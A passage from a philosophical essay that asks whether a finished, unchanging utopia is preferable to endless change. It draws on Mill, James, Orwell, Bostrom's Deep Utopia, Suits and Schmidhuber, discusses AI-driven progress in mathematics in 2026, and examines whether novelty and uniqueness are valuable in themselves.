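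Mill's "No!" is weaker evidence against a finished world than it seems. He was depressed, and nothing else pleased him at the time. He was also living for a goal that nobody could ever complete, which is roughly what people who favour open-ended change recommend, and he became depressed anyway. The "tranquil contemplation" that helped him would still be possible in a world that never changed. But he also came to think that people find happiness only while aiming at something else, such as the improvement of mankind or an art pursued for its own sake. That is harder to reconcile with a solved world, though people there could still pursue art.

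The American philosopher William James went to Chautauqua, a summer community on a lake in New York State, for a day and stayed for a week. By his account, it had a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport, model schools and daily lectures, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. When he left, he was astonished to hear himself say "Ouf! What a relief!" He decided that Chautauqua lacked danger and struggle, and that once people are merely eating the fruits of victory, "things become ignoble".

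James soon revised this view. In the rest of the essay, included in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (James, 1899), he recalls seeing a workman high on an iron building and realising that ordinary labour was full of the heroism he had missed. He then noticed that hardship isn't enough, since a man who endures it only for beer and tobacco inspires nobody. He concluded that a significant life joins effort to an ideal. The ideal must be new, but only to the person who holds it, so an unchanging society could supply it to each generation. In this sense, James agreed with philosophers who say that the world has "no progress, no real history".

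James was sure that people would always have the chance to work hard for an ideal. But the workman in his example shows courage because a city wants a building and he could fall while putting it up. His courage would serve no purpose if a machine could do the job in an afternoon.

George Orwell, writing under the name John Freeman (1943), asked why imagined happy societies are so unattractive. He thought the Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because for once they have enough to eat, and Christmas comes only once a year. Writers who try to describe permanent happiness, from Swift to Wells, produce people nobody would want to live with. Orwell compared these writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He suggested that people may be unable to imagine happiness except as relief, and that socialists should aim at human brotherhood rather than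 happiness.

Orwell's evidence comes from books, so it shows mainly how hard permanent happiness is to write about. A person who hasn't had toothache for twenty years doesn't rejoice about it every morning, but she would be foolish to want it back. Where happiness does need contrast, a static society could still provide that contrast. Orwell explains medieval spring songs by the fresh meat and vegetables that followed months of salt pork, a contrast that came from the same seasons repeating every year.

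### Two kinds of redundancy

The solved world in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes beyond anything Mill or Orwell feared. Bostrom calls it "post-instrumental" and separates two stages of redundancy, which Hammerton (2024) sets out in a review of the book. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, with more art, sport, conversation and love of nature.

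In "deep redundancy", people have no practical reason to make an effort even in their own time. Tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, so they wouldn't need to exercise. If they wanted to know Greek, a machine could edit it into their brains. The writer Calum Chace adds shopping and gardening to the pastimes that would feel pointless. Even raising children might feel that way. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports Bostrom's view that machines would become better at child care.

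In a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton. People have always had to earn money and brush their teeth, and these needs give their lives structure. He asks what would provide that structure if the needs were gone.

Being unneeded is different from living in a world that stands still, and either can happen without the other.

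| | People depend on one another's work | Machines do everything better |
|---|---|---|
| The way of life stays the same | A village that farms, nurses and teaches as it did ten thousand years ago | A solved world that has reached its final form |
| The way of life keeps changing | The world today | Machines create new arts and sciences every year, and people enjoy them |

An objection to stasis applies to both worlds in the top row, including the village, where everyone has plenty to do, while an objection to being unneeded applies to both on the right. Chace doubts that people will ever run out of problems, and prefers what Kevin Kelly calls "protopia", where life is already very good and gets a little better every day. But if machines made all the improvements, people in a protopia would be just as redundant as people in a finished utopia. The village, though static, would have given James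 all the struggle he missed at Chautauqua.

### What people could still do

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander orders Bostrom's remedies by how strictly a person defines cheating. Someone who doesn't mind cheating could have a machine keep her in bliss. Bostrom thinks people dismiss this option too quickly, and that pleasure might turn out to be the single most important thing in utopia.

A slightly stricter person wants her pleasure to be about something, such as a beautiful painting or a scientific truth. Bostrom points out that some traditional pictures of heaven meet this standard, since the blessed feel love and joy in response to contemplating God. Alexander gives the more ordinary example of a British aristocrat who spends his days reading the paper and walking his dog, and his evenings reading Jane Austen. His life may not be fascinating, but nobody considers his pleasures cheating.

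Someone who wants to do things as well as admire them could play games. Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose". A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole herself, using a golf club, and because that restriction is part of her goal, no machine can achieve the goal for her. Alexander notes that climbing Everest already works this way, since people who could hire a helicopter prefer to walk.

Bostrom argues that other people can supply real goals to those who feel that a goal they made up for themselves isn't a real one. If Ann cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants her to do a certain thing herself, she has a purpose that she can't hand over to a machine. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky" when somebody arranges it, for example by pledging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, but it also happens all the time naturally. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, mentions the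 wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if a friend had a machine write it, even if it's very good. The Independent gives Bostrom's example of making a present by hand for someone you love.

People with the strictest standards for purpose want one that nobody created for their benefit. Bostrom suggests tradition and ritual for them, because a congregation that sent robots to church at Easter would not be keeping Easter. An atheist could honour a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. Bostrom thinks many such "quiet values" already exist and that people overlook them because urgent needs take up their attention.

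The examples of love and tradition are better than the games because they show a limit to deep redundancy. When people care who does something, a machine that does it better is no substitute. A child might have a wonderful robot nurse and still want her father at the school play. This limit lasts only as long as people go on caring, and Bostrom admits that artificial companions might become so appealing that a new generation would regard the preference for human company as a hang-up. A static society would have an advantage here, because its customs would give people the same parts to play in every generation, whereas constant change might end those customs.

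### A utopia of game players

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave games a much larger role in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The player has a goal she could describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line before anyone else. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as cutting across the field, and she accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

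Suits then imagined people who could instantly have anything they wanted, including knowledge and peace of mind. One of them gets restless and decides to build a house by hand. Another wants to be a scientist, although computers already hold all the answers, so he works on a problem without looking up the solution, as people do with crosswords. Both have chosen an inefficient method for the sake of using it, so by Suits's definition they are playing games. The Grasshopper concludes that people in utopia would have nothing left to do but play games, and that game playing is therefore the ideal of human existence.

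Bostrom's list is longer, and it's hard to see why he should shorten it. The father at the school play is there because his daughter wants him to be, not to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, and he has no more efficient way to attend.

The Grasshopper is also uneasy about his own utopia. He has a vision in which the builder and the scientist decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again. They convince everyone else and outlaw the computers, and eventually people believe that building and science are necessary for survival.

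### Whether loving the good is enough

Thaddeus Metz, who holds that Mother Teresa's life would be meaningful even if she were bored, because she helps people, has a theory that explains what is missing from a game. He first proposed that the good, the true and the beautiful give life great meaning when people direct their reason, positively and substantially, towards "fundamental conditions of human existence". Roughly, a condition is fundamental if it explains many others. Discovering a law of nature meets this standard, unlike collecting bottle caps.

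Hammerton reports that Bostrom takes Metz's theory to require that people actually produce something of value, and concedes that people in a solved world would fail this test. Metz's formula doesn't mention results, but the philosopher Iddo Landau thinks Metz's examples make meaning depend on consequences more than Metz would like. Mother Teresa seems to be one of those examples. Her life would look much less impressive if the people she nursed would have recovered just as well without her.

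Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good. People in a solved world would have far more good to love and far more time to love it. In his own theory of meaning, a purpose can give a person's life meaning if it takes up much of her time and reaches beyond her everyday concerns, even if pursuing it produces nothing.

He is right about some lives. A very old woman who delights in her grandchildren but can no longer do anything for them doesn't have a meaningless life. It is less clear that someone could love the good for three hundred years without ever having the chance to promote it. Part of loving people is being ready to help them, and in a solved world they would hardly ever need help. That readiness would still be a real virtue, like the courage of a lifeguard at a pool where nobody has ever got into difficulty, but most people would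 think a lifeguard who had saved someone had done more with his life.

Bostrom also argues that even if utopian lives had less meaning, they might make up for it in other ways. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another, so readers can't tell whether utopia would be better overall. Suppose that a life today scores 5 for enjoyment and 6 for purpose, while a life in utopia scores 9 and 1. If a point of purpose is worth as much as a point of enjoyment, today's life scores higher, by 11 to 10. If purpose is worth half as much, utopia scores higher, by 9.5 to 8. Someone who thinks that enjoyment counts only in proportion to purpose would multiply the scores instead, giving today's life 30 and utopia 9. Bostrom's optimism depends on which of these methods is right, although he could fairly reply that the comparison leaves out the end of disease and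 poverty, which would raise utopia's score.

None of this depends on whether the world changes. If machines discovered a new science every decade, people could admire it, but they still wouldn't have produced it.

### Contests with no surprises

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training, so an unknown lifter might turn out to be extraordinary. He imagines a computer that takes a person's genes and training plan and calculates exactly how much she will be able to lift in one or two years. The few people with the best genes would then compete only on how closely they followed the perfect plan, and one of them might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. He thinks religion could suffer in the same way, because going to church might feel like paying taxes if people knew for certain which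 faith was true and what each prayer achieved.

This objection to complete knowledge applies equally to static and changing worlds. A society that never learned any genetics could enjoy weightlifting for ever, while rapid change wouldn't preserve that enjoyment in a society whose computers were good enough to predict the results. People could also agree not to run the calculation, as fans avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded, or they could play games with dice. Certainty doesn't spoil every effort either, since a pianist who knows that a sonata will take her six months to learn may still want to spend that time learning it.

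Hanson has less sympathy with the inquiry. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that in a future full of vastly more capable creatures, he would rather know what they would do than what someone like him might do there. He also thinks people like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He doubts that whoever did live in such a world would share Bostrom's values, which he considers typical of left-wing academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom says little, for example, about honour or having vast numbers of descendants.

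Finally, Hanson is sure that future cultures will differ greatly from ours. If so, they may not mind being unneeded, just as many aristocrats were proud of not having to work. But a prediction about what people will want doesn't settle whether anyone today should welcome such a future. Some of his other values would fare better than others in a solved world. People could have any number of descendants, but they would find it harder to win honour by defending a city that nothing could threaten.

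In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom raises but barely develops the idea that some places could suspend utopia, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. It is the only idea in the book that Alexander likes without reservation, and he extends it to farming villages where people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. He sees that somebody would have to decide whether a dying climber may change her mind and call for help.

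By Suits's definition, the adults who moved to such a village would still be playing a game, because they chose to give up an easier way of getting food. Their children would not be. A girl born there would have to help with the harvest or go hungry, so her work would have the kind of purpose her parents wanted. But she would have it only because they had needlessly put her in danger of starving.

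## Whether novelty can run out

People who favour open-ended change usually assume that there will always be something new to find. If they are wrong, a civilisation that keeps changing will eventually become as static as one that settled down early. Something new will always be available in a trivial sense, because exact repetition is easy to avoid, but it is harder to say how much of it will be worth having.

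### How easy it is never to repeat

A mind with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states, since each bit is either 0 or 1. Within 2^N steps, it must return to a state it has been in before. If it receives nothing from outside and follows fixed rules that determine what happens next, it will then repeat the same cycle for ever.

A mind as large as a human one could take a very long time to run out of new states. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), assumes that a brain has about 10^10 neurons with 10^4 connections each, and that each connection stores at most six bits. That makes at most 6 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 10^15. A mind with 10^15 bits has about 10^(3×10^14) possible states, which is a 1 followed by 300 trillion zeros. If it went through a billion states a second, the number of years needed to go through them all would have only sixteen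 or seventeen fewer zeros.

A mind that can keep adding memory never has to repeat a state. It needs only log₂ T bits to go through T steps without repeating, so each added bit doubles how long it can go without a repeat. At a billion steps a second, 85 bits are enough for a billion years, and 221 bits are enough for 10^50 years.

Adding a clock to a mind would be enough to keep it from ever being in exactly the same state twice. Peer, the character in *Permutation City* who makes table legs, never repeats a state because he keeps count of the legs, but few people would find that kind of novelty reassuring.

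### Interest as learning

Schmidhuber offers a stricter measure. He thinks of a learner as someone who keeps a record of everything she has observed and looks for shorter ways to describe it. Newton's law of gravity takes up one line, but anyone who knows it can describe thousands of falling objects far more briefly. Einstein's theory then accounts for some of what Newton's law left over. For Schmidhuber, a thing is interesting for as long as the learner's description of it is getting shorter, and its interest is the rate at which that happens. Over a single step of learning, this comes to

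interest = C(old method, record) − C(new method, record),

where C is the number of bits that a method needs to describe the record. Both methods have to describe the same record, or the comparison would be unfair.

Suppose someone studies three signals, each 1,000 binary digits long. The first is all zeros, which she already knows how to describe. The second comes from tossing a coin. In the third, every second digit is 0, and the other 500 digits are a block of 50 repeated ten times. She notices the third signal's pattern of zeros in the first hour and its repeated block in the second hour. The table shows how many bits she needs to describe each signal, ignoring the few needed to state a rule.

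| Signal | At first | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hidden pattern | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The zeros and the coin tosses never interest her, because her description of them never gets shorter. The hidden pattern has an interest of 500 in the first hour and 450 in the second. In the third hour it has none, like the other two.

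The savings on any fixed record add up to the length of its first description minus the length of its last, so these 1,000 digits could never give her more than 1,000 bits of interest. To stay interested, she needs new observations that contain patterns she hasn't found yet. But she usually can't be certain that an old record is used up, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a record. Likewise, a civilisation that had stopped making discoveries usually couldn't be certain that there were none left to make.

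Schmidhuber's measure reflects how much there is to learn, not how much the knowledge matters. Saving 500 bits when compressing a list of car number plates counts as much as saving 500 bits on the motions of the planets. He also deliberately leaves out other pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition for a process that never stops being interesting. They imagine an observer who watches a system turn out one product after another and tries to predict the next ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

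- *Novelty:* for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Someone who stopped watching today would find that harder products always lay ahead.
- *Learnability:* whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Someone who watches for longer makes better predictions.

A television showing random static lacks novelty, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about static. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels isn't learnable, because what the viewer learned from earlier channels doesn't help with the next one.

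Whether novelty runs out depends on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues describe a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student could learn from it for years, a mouse could learn nothing, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new. They also describe a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles until her memory is full. After that, she forgets old articles as she reads new ones, and she will struggle with the chain rule if she has forgotten what a derivative is. So a mind needs much more memory to go on learning than the few extra bits it needs to avoid repeating itself.

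The definition has a loophole because it sets no minimum size for what is new. Suppose a workshop makes table legs whose shape drifts so slowly that the observer's error, in thousandths of an inch, is 1 − 1/(1 + T − t). This error grows for someone who has stopped watching and shrinks for someone who watches longer, so the workshop counts as open-ended even though the error never reaches a thousandth of an inch.

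### Whether cleverer minds run out sooner

Before he took up table legs, Peer had proved new results in group theory, written more than three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Yudkowsky finds this passage horrifying, since it seems to suggest that a long enough life exhausts everything better than carpentry. (One reader replied that Peer's software chooses his passions at random, so he may not have run out of anything.)

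In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky begins with a reason to think Peer's situation is realistic. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers ideas that apply far beyond it, such as a sequence of moves that makes one small change and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. She learns less from a second cube or a bigger one. Learning is fun, he writes, "but it uses up fun", and a cleverer person learns faster, so it seems that cleverer people have less fun in total.

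Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion because a chimpanzee can't understand the cube at all. The problems worth a mind's time are those that are neither trivial nor impossible for it. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, but others become possible. He expects the second group to be larger, and thinks that even slow growth would be enough. If a mind with N bits of memory had only N² problems worth solving, a mind with 10^15 bits would have 10^30. Solving one per second would take about 3 × 10^22 years.

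They would still run out one day if the mind stayed the same size. The table shows how much more memory each kind of mind would need to last a hundred times longer.

| What the mind must do | Extra memory needed |
|---|---|
| Never be in the same state twice | About 7 more bits |
| Never run out of problems, if it has N² of them | Ten times as much |
| Remember everything it experiences, in full | A hundred times as much |

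If a civilisation can only ever reach a finite amount of matter, its memory and its supply of problems are both limited. But if Yudkowsky's guess is right, that limit is too remote to give anyone alive now a reason to prefer a static world.

The guess that deep ideas might never run out has little support. Yudkowsky argues for it using the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a simple computer with n internal states can run before it stops, if it starts with a blank tape and does eventually stop. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five states, the answer is 47,176,870, which was only a conjecture when he wrote but has since been proved. For six, the answer has at least 2,880 digits. No single program can work out the answer for every n. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger machines will always do things that nobody could have worked out from the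 smaller ones, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

It does show that mathematics has endless facts that don't follow from any one theory. But a fact that nothing simpler explains is rather like a coin toss, which is boring by Schmidhuber's measure. One reader asked what use it would be to know the answer for 254 states, and another couldn't see why the nth arbitrary theorem was any better than the nth table leg.

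The second reader also worried that if people could copy an insight straight from one brain to another, learning it slowly would feel like pretending, and only discoveries that were new to everyone would count. Ten billion people would then use up the supply of discoveries ten billion times as fast as one person would. *Book Review*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, reports that Bostrom also asks whether huge populations would exhaust the chances to be interesting, and the reviewer was left unsure what kind of interestingness he valued. The worry has less force for anyone who enjoys learning what others already know, as children do.

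### Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom expects the supply to dwindle much sooner. In *Deep Utopia*, he forecasts that objective interestingness, as opposed to how interested people feel, will probably peak around the time machines become superintelligent. It might stay very high for a decade or so and then gradually fall well below the level of even the duller periods of history. By then, he thinks, people or machines may have made the most important discoveries.

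His forecast concerns the importance of discoveries, so an endless supply of minor ones wouldn't refute it. Suppose the nth discovery is worth 1/n as much as the first. The total value then grows without limit, but the millionth discovery adds only a millionth as much as the first. Some subjects clearly work like this. Geographers will always have another stream to map, but explorers have found all the continents and nobody will discover another.

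Bostrom doesn't think such a future would be dreary. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, he compares it to "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules and bounds. Such a future would be much the same at one level but endlessly rich at others.

A kaleidoscope never needs to repeat a picture exactly. But someone who has watched it long enough to learn its rules, like the viewer of the static, sees a different picture each time and is never surprised. By the standard of Hughes and colleagues, the kaleidoscope would no longer be open-ended for her, though she might still love looking at it. Bostrom's image therefore describes a pleasant kind of stasis, and people who want open-ended change could reasonably say it isn't what they meant.

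A natural reply to Bostrom is that ideas don't run out, because every new idea combines older ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 groups of all sizes, and each further idea doubles the number of groups. Some processes are also so complex that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them, so they should always be able to surprise us.

This reply shows that there will always be new combinations, but most combinations are worthless. If each new idea doubles the number of combinations but halves the share that are good, the number of good ones never grows. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an AI system that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Even with so many tasks, its new abilities began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the system's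 network, so a larger learner in a richer world might have kept gaining abilities for longer.

The reply may also concede too much. If every new idea is only a rearrangement of old ones, the whole history of thought is itself a very large kaleidoscope. A better reply would be that some combinations make new kinds of combination possible, as writing made new kinds of story possible.

### Mathematics in 2026

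Mathematics gives the first real chance to see what happens when machines start answering a subject's hardest questions. *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a summer in which AI models seemed to prove decades-old conjectures every week. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that the equations for the flow of fluids can sometimes "blow up", as reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems in 2000, and that mathematicians had solved one of them by the start of 2026. During 2026, mathematicians working with AI announced solutions to two more, including the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved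 with the company's model Claude.

Many young mathematicians reacted as if something were running out. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all of them replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

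That figure is about careers, and it could be just as high if good questions were endless. People may leave because machines answer the questions faster, or because universities might stop paying them to try. Brandenberger and colleagues also warn that the survey did not collect data rigorously.

In the written answers, one mathematician reported deciding against at least two projects because an AI might solve a well-known conjecture after months of human work on it. Another thought that beginners might soon have no problems left that they could solve and machines couldn't. A third found it harder to justify building a theory step by step once a machine had forced a solution to the problem the theory was meant to solve. Building fewer theories could reduce novelty, because theories built for one problem often suggest others.

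Whether mathematics runs out of worthwhile problems depends on how many new ones each solution raises. Suppose there are 1,000 worthwhile open problems, and each solution raises r more on average. If r is 0.5, mathematicians and machines will run out after solving 2,000 problems. If r is 0.9, they will run out after solving 10,000. If r is 1 or more, they should never run out.

We can't infer r from the successes of 2026, because they mostly concern problems posed long ago. A sudden ability to solve old problems would produce a burst of results whether new problems were appearing quickly or slowly. So the year is equally consistent with Bostrom's forecast of a peak and with endless growth. Counting the open problems in new papers might not settle the question either. One respondent wrote that nobody can put open problems or future directions in a paper any more, because someone else will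 use AI to solve them first.

There is better evidence that mathematics hasn't run out yet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied a program that looks for ever shorter descriptions of a string of digits. They proved that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple kinds of computer gave the same result. If fields of study behave at all like strings of digits, a long time without a breakthrough is a reason to suspect that a field is exhausted. In late 2026, breakthroughs in mathematics were frequent.

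Some mathematicians expect much more novelty. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, describe a "rapidly expanding mathematical landscape" and think people will still have to choose which questions matter, although AI may eventually do that better too. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking only what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and wants them to decide what they want to happen. If people can partly choose what interests them, they could keep finding new things interesting for as long as they liked. But Peer's software chooses his interests too, so a choice has to rest on more than the wish to stay interested.

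Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which progress stalls even though machines are far better at mathematics than people. He doesn't predict this, and he would blame badly designed institutions for it rather than a shortage of things to discover. A society might therefore stop discovering new things even though many remained to be found.

Discoveries may also continue without people being able to follow them. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti (2026) expects machines to get so far ahead that nobody could reach the frontier in a lifetime of study, however narrow the topic. The computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. Mathematics could then remain open-ended for the machines while people could no longer understand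 what was being discovered.

Even then, people would have plenty of existing knowledge to learn. One of Brandenberger and colleagues' respondents was fairly relaxed about AI because making new discoveries had never been her main aim: "I just wanted to know". For someone like her, a theorem that a machine proved last year is as new as one that nobody has proved. She would run out of new things to learn only if she learned everything within her reach, and like the reader with a very large library, she is unlikely to do that in one lifetime.

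## Whether novelty is good in itself

Someone who works through a machine's proof learns something new to her, although the theorem is no longer new to the world. Both kinds of newness differ from uniqueness, since a thing is *unique* only if nothing else like it exists. When a new phone goes on sale, the shops may hold a million identical ones, which are new to the world but not unique. The last surviving copy of a medieval poem is unique even though it is centuries old.

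An unchanging society can preserve unique things and give every generation things that are new to them, but it can't produce anything new to the world. People who favour open-ended change because they value novelty for its own sake therefore have to show that newness to the world is worth having.

### Four test cases

New things usually bring knowledge, surprise or achievement, so it is hard to tell whether their newness adds value of its own. It is easier to tell when some of these are missing.

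In February 1940, the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the Academy of Sciences in Paris a sealed envelope containing a paper on random processes. He died that June, and nobody opened the envelope until 2000, by which time other people had found similar results independently. Suppose the envelope had burned unopened. Doeblin would still have understood something difficult and worked it out himself. Now suppose a computer proves a new theorem overnight and deletes the proof before anyone reads it. The theorem is just as new to the world, but it is hard to see what anyone would have lost if the computer had been switched off. Doeblin's discovery therefore seems to have been good because of the knowledge and achievement it involved, rather than because it was new.

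The second case is a theorem proved again by someone unaware of the first proof. Srinivasa Ramanujan largely taught himself mathematics in India, and the English mathematician G. H. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work there was rediscovery. Ramanujan still had the knowledge, the surprise and the achievement. Mathematics gained less than it would have from new theorems, but the loss was in usefulness rather than in anything good in itself.

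To set usefulness aside, suppose two planets a thousand light years apart never communicate, and the same theorem is proved on both, five hundred years later on one than on the other. The later proof doesn't seem to be worth any less. Which proof came first even depends on how the observer is moving, because light can't travel between the planets in five hundred years. A defender of novelty could say that a proof is new whenever no earlier proof influenced it. Both proofs would then be new, but so would Ramanujan's rediscoveries, and the value would lie in the achievement of working something out independently.

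Suppose a woman who loves a symphony loses all memory of it and then hears it again. If she enjoys it as much as she did at her real first hearing, her enjoyment comes from surprise, and it makes no difference that she has heard it before. People who wish they could read a favourite novel again for the first time seem to want this. But few of them would want to forget it before every reading, because someone who knows a work well notices things that a beginner misses. The woman only relearns what she had forgotten about the symphony.

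Finally, suppose someone invents a new kind of torture that hurts exactly as much as an old one. If novelty were good wherever it occurred, the new torture would be better than the old one in one respect, and most people would deny that. The inventor's skill is harder to judge. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends the principle that pursuing something good is good and pursuing something bad is bad. Gwen Bradford, in *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion* (2013), finds a puzzle here, because achievements get at least part of their value from the pursuit itself, even when the goal is evil. So someone might see a little value in the inventor's ingenuity while hating its use. If a malfunctioning machine had produced the new torture, there would be no ingenuity to admire, and the torture's novelty would have no appeal.

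Someone who values novelty can hold that it improves only things that are already good. Some philosophers have made the same claim about uniqueness.

### The last Stradivarius

Philosophers who follow G. E. Moore hold that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself. On that view, neither newness nor uniqueness could give a thing intrinsic value, since both depend on what else exists or has existed. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree, and add that promoting a valuable thing isn't the only fitting response to it.

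Kagan suggests that uniqueness adds value only to things that already have some. Rare stamps are the usual example of things valued for being unusual. In 1918 the United States printed a sheet of a hundred stamps with the aeroplane upside down, and collectors prize them because nearly all the others were printed correctly. Kagan limits the claim to things that already have value because a toothbrush that leaves the factory twisted is also unusual, yet nobody thinks it has intrinsic value.

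Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, doubts that being unique makes a thing more valuable. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. If uniqueness made a violin more valuable, and people have some reason to make the world contain more value, they would have some reason to smash all but one. Losing the other violins would outweigh that reason, but Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to smash them. A defender could say that the reason exists but is too small to notice. In that case, uniqueness adds too little value to explain why people would go to far greater lengths to protect the last Stradivarius (Bradford says she would take a bullet for it) than to protect one of several.

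Her own explanation is that such things have *irreplaceable value*. They are good because of features that nothing can acquire again, such as having been painted by Monet. She suggests that the strength of the reason to protect each such object is roughly 100/x, where x is the number left. It is about 0.15 when there are 650 violins, 50 when there are two, and 100 when there is one. Irreplaceable value therefore gives people a strong reason to preserve the things that have it, but no reason to make more of them. She thinks artists have good reasons to create, but those reasons come from the worth of creative activity and of the art, and uniqueness is a byproduct.

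Nothing can become the first of its kind later, either. If Bradford is right, people should preserve the first printed books, but they needn't keep producing new firsts for the sake of it. An unchanging society could do everything her view requires by taking good care of the firsts it already has in museums.

But her argument about the violins doesn't refute the claim that novelty improves good things. Smashing 649 violins would make the last one unique, but it wouldn't make it any newer. So someone who thinks a good symphony is better for being new to the world has no reason to destroy the old ones.

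The prestige of being first is the best everyday evidence that people value newness to the world. The supporters of Newton and Leibniz quarrelled for years over who had invented calculus first, although each man had worked it out independently. A skilled painter could produce a fine picture in Monet's style today, but no museum would hang it beside the originals.

Admiration for originality can also be explained without assuming that novelty is good in itself. A scientific community has a practical reason to reward the first person to make a discovery, because repeating it usually adds less. Being first is also a sign of ability. Monet and his friends had to work out how to paint in the Impressionist style, while a later painter only had to look at their pictures. Being first earns little admiration when it takes no skill. The first baby of the new year may get its photograph in the newspaper,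 but people don't think its birth is better than the next one.

### Does the origin of the desire count against it?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests several explanations of why people care about interestingness. One is that people have an instinct to learn or a bias towards exploring, because seeking out new information and varied challenges helped their ancestors acquire knowledge and skills.

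A critic of novelty could argue that, if Bostrom's explanation is right, people would be drawn to new things whether or not novelty was good in itself, so the attraction is no evidence that it is. Since the case for novelty's intrinsic value rests largely on that attraction, it would then have little support.

But the same argument would work against almost everything people value. Evolution would have made people hate pain and love their children whether or not pain is bad and love is good. If those feelings are also worthless as evidence, the critic has undermined the reason to think happiness is good, and happiness is what makes an unchanging world attractive.

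The belief that novelty is good in itself may be harder to defend than the belief that pain is bad, however. People in pain seem to know it is bad from how it feels, but being new to the world has no feeling of its own. A listener can't tell from the sound of a piece whether somebody wrote another just like it in 1740 and never showed it to anyone. The belief that novelty is good therefore has to rest on reactions to imagined cases. An instinct for learning could easily distort those reactions, because it might respond to a new thing even when the imagined case includes nothing useful to learn. Most of the attraction disappears in the case of the deleted proof, where nobody learns or feels anything, as one would expect if people had wanted learning all along.

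People may now want novelty for its own sake, whatever it once led to, as Yudkowsky said of boredom. Bostrom calls values that change from means to ends in this way "intrinsified" and compares them to flywheels, which keep turning after the push has stopped. A girl may start the piano to please her parents and end up loving music, and few people would call her love a mistake because of how it began. But a miser also starts by wanting money for what it can buy and ends up wanting it for itself, and most people think he has gone wrong. Both values began as means, so their origin can't explain why one is sensible and the other foolish.

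It is more useful to ask what the pianist and the miser each find good now in what they value. The pianist can point to the music, while the miser can point only to things he will never buy. An artist asked what is good about making something nobody has made before will probably mention the surprise, the freedom from imitation or what she learned on the way. Each of those is good, but she could have had any of them even if, unknown to her, somebody had already made the same work. By this test, newness to the world looks more like the miser's money than the pianist's music, though someone who simply finds newness good may not accept that every value must be explained by another.

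Kagan argues that a thing's intrinsic value may depend partly on its instrumental value. One of his examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be worth treasuring for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. In the same way, the discovery of penicillin might have intrinsic value partly because it saved so many lives. Novelties in a perfect world could not gain intrinsic value this way, because they could not make anything better.

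### The psychologically rich life

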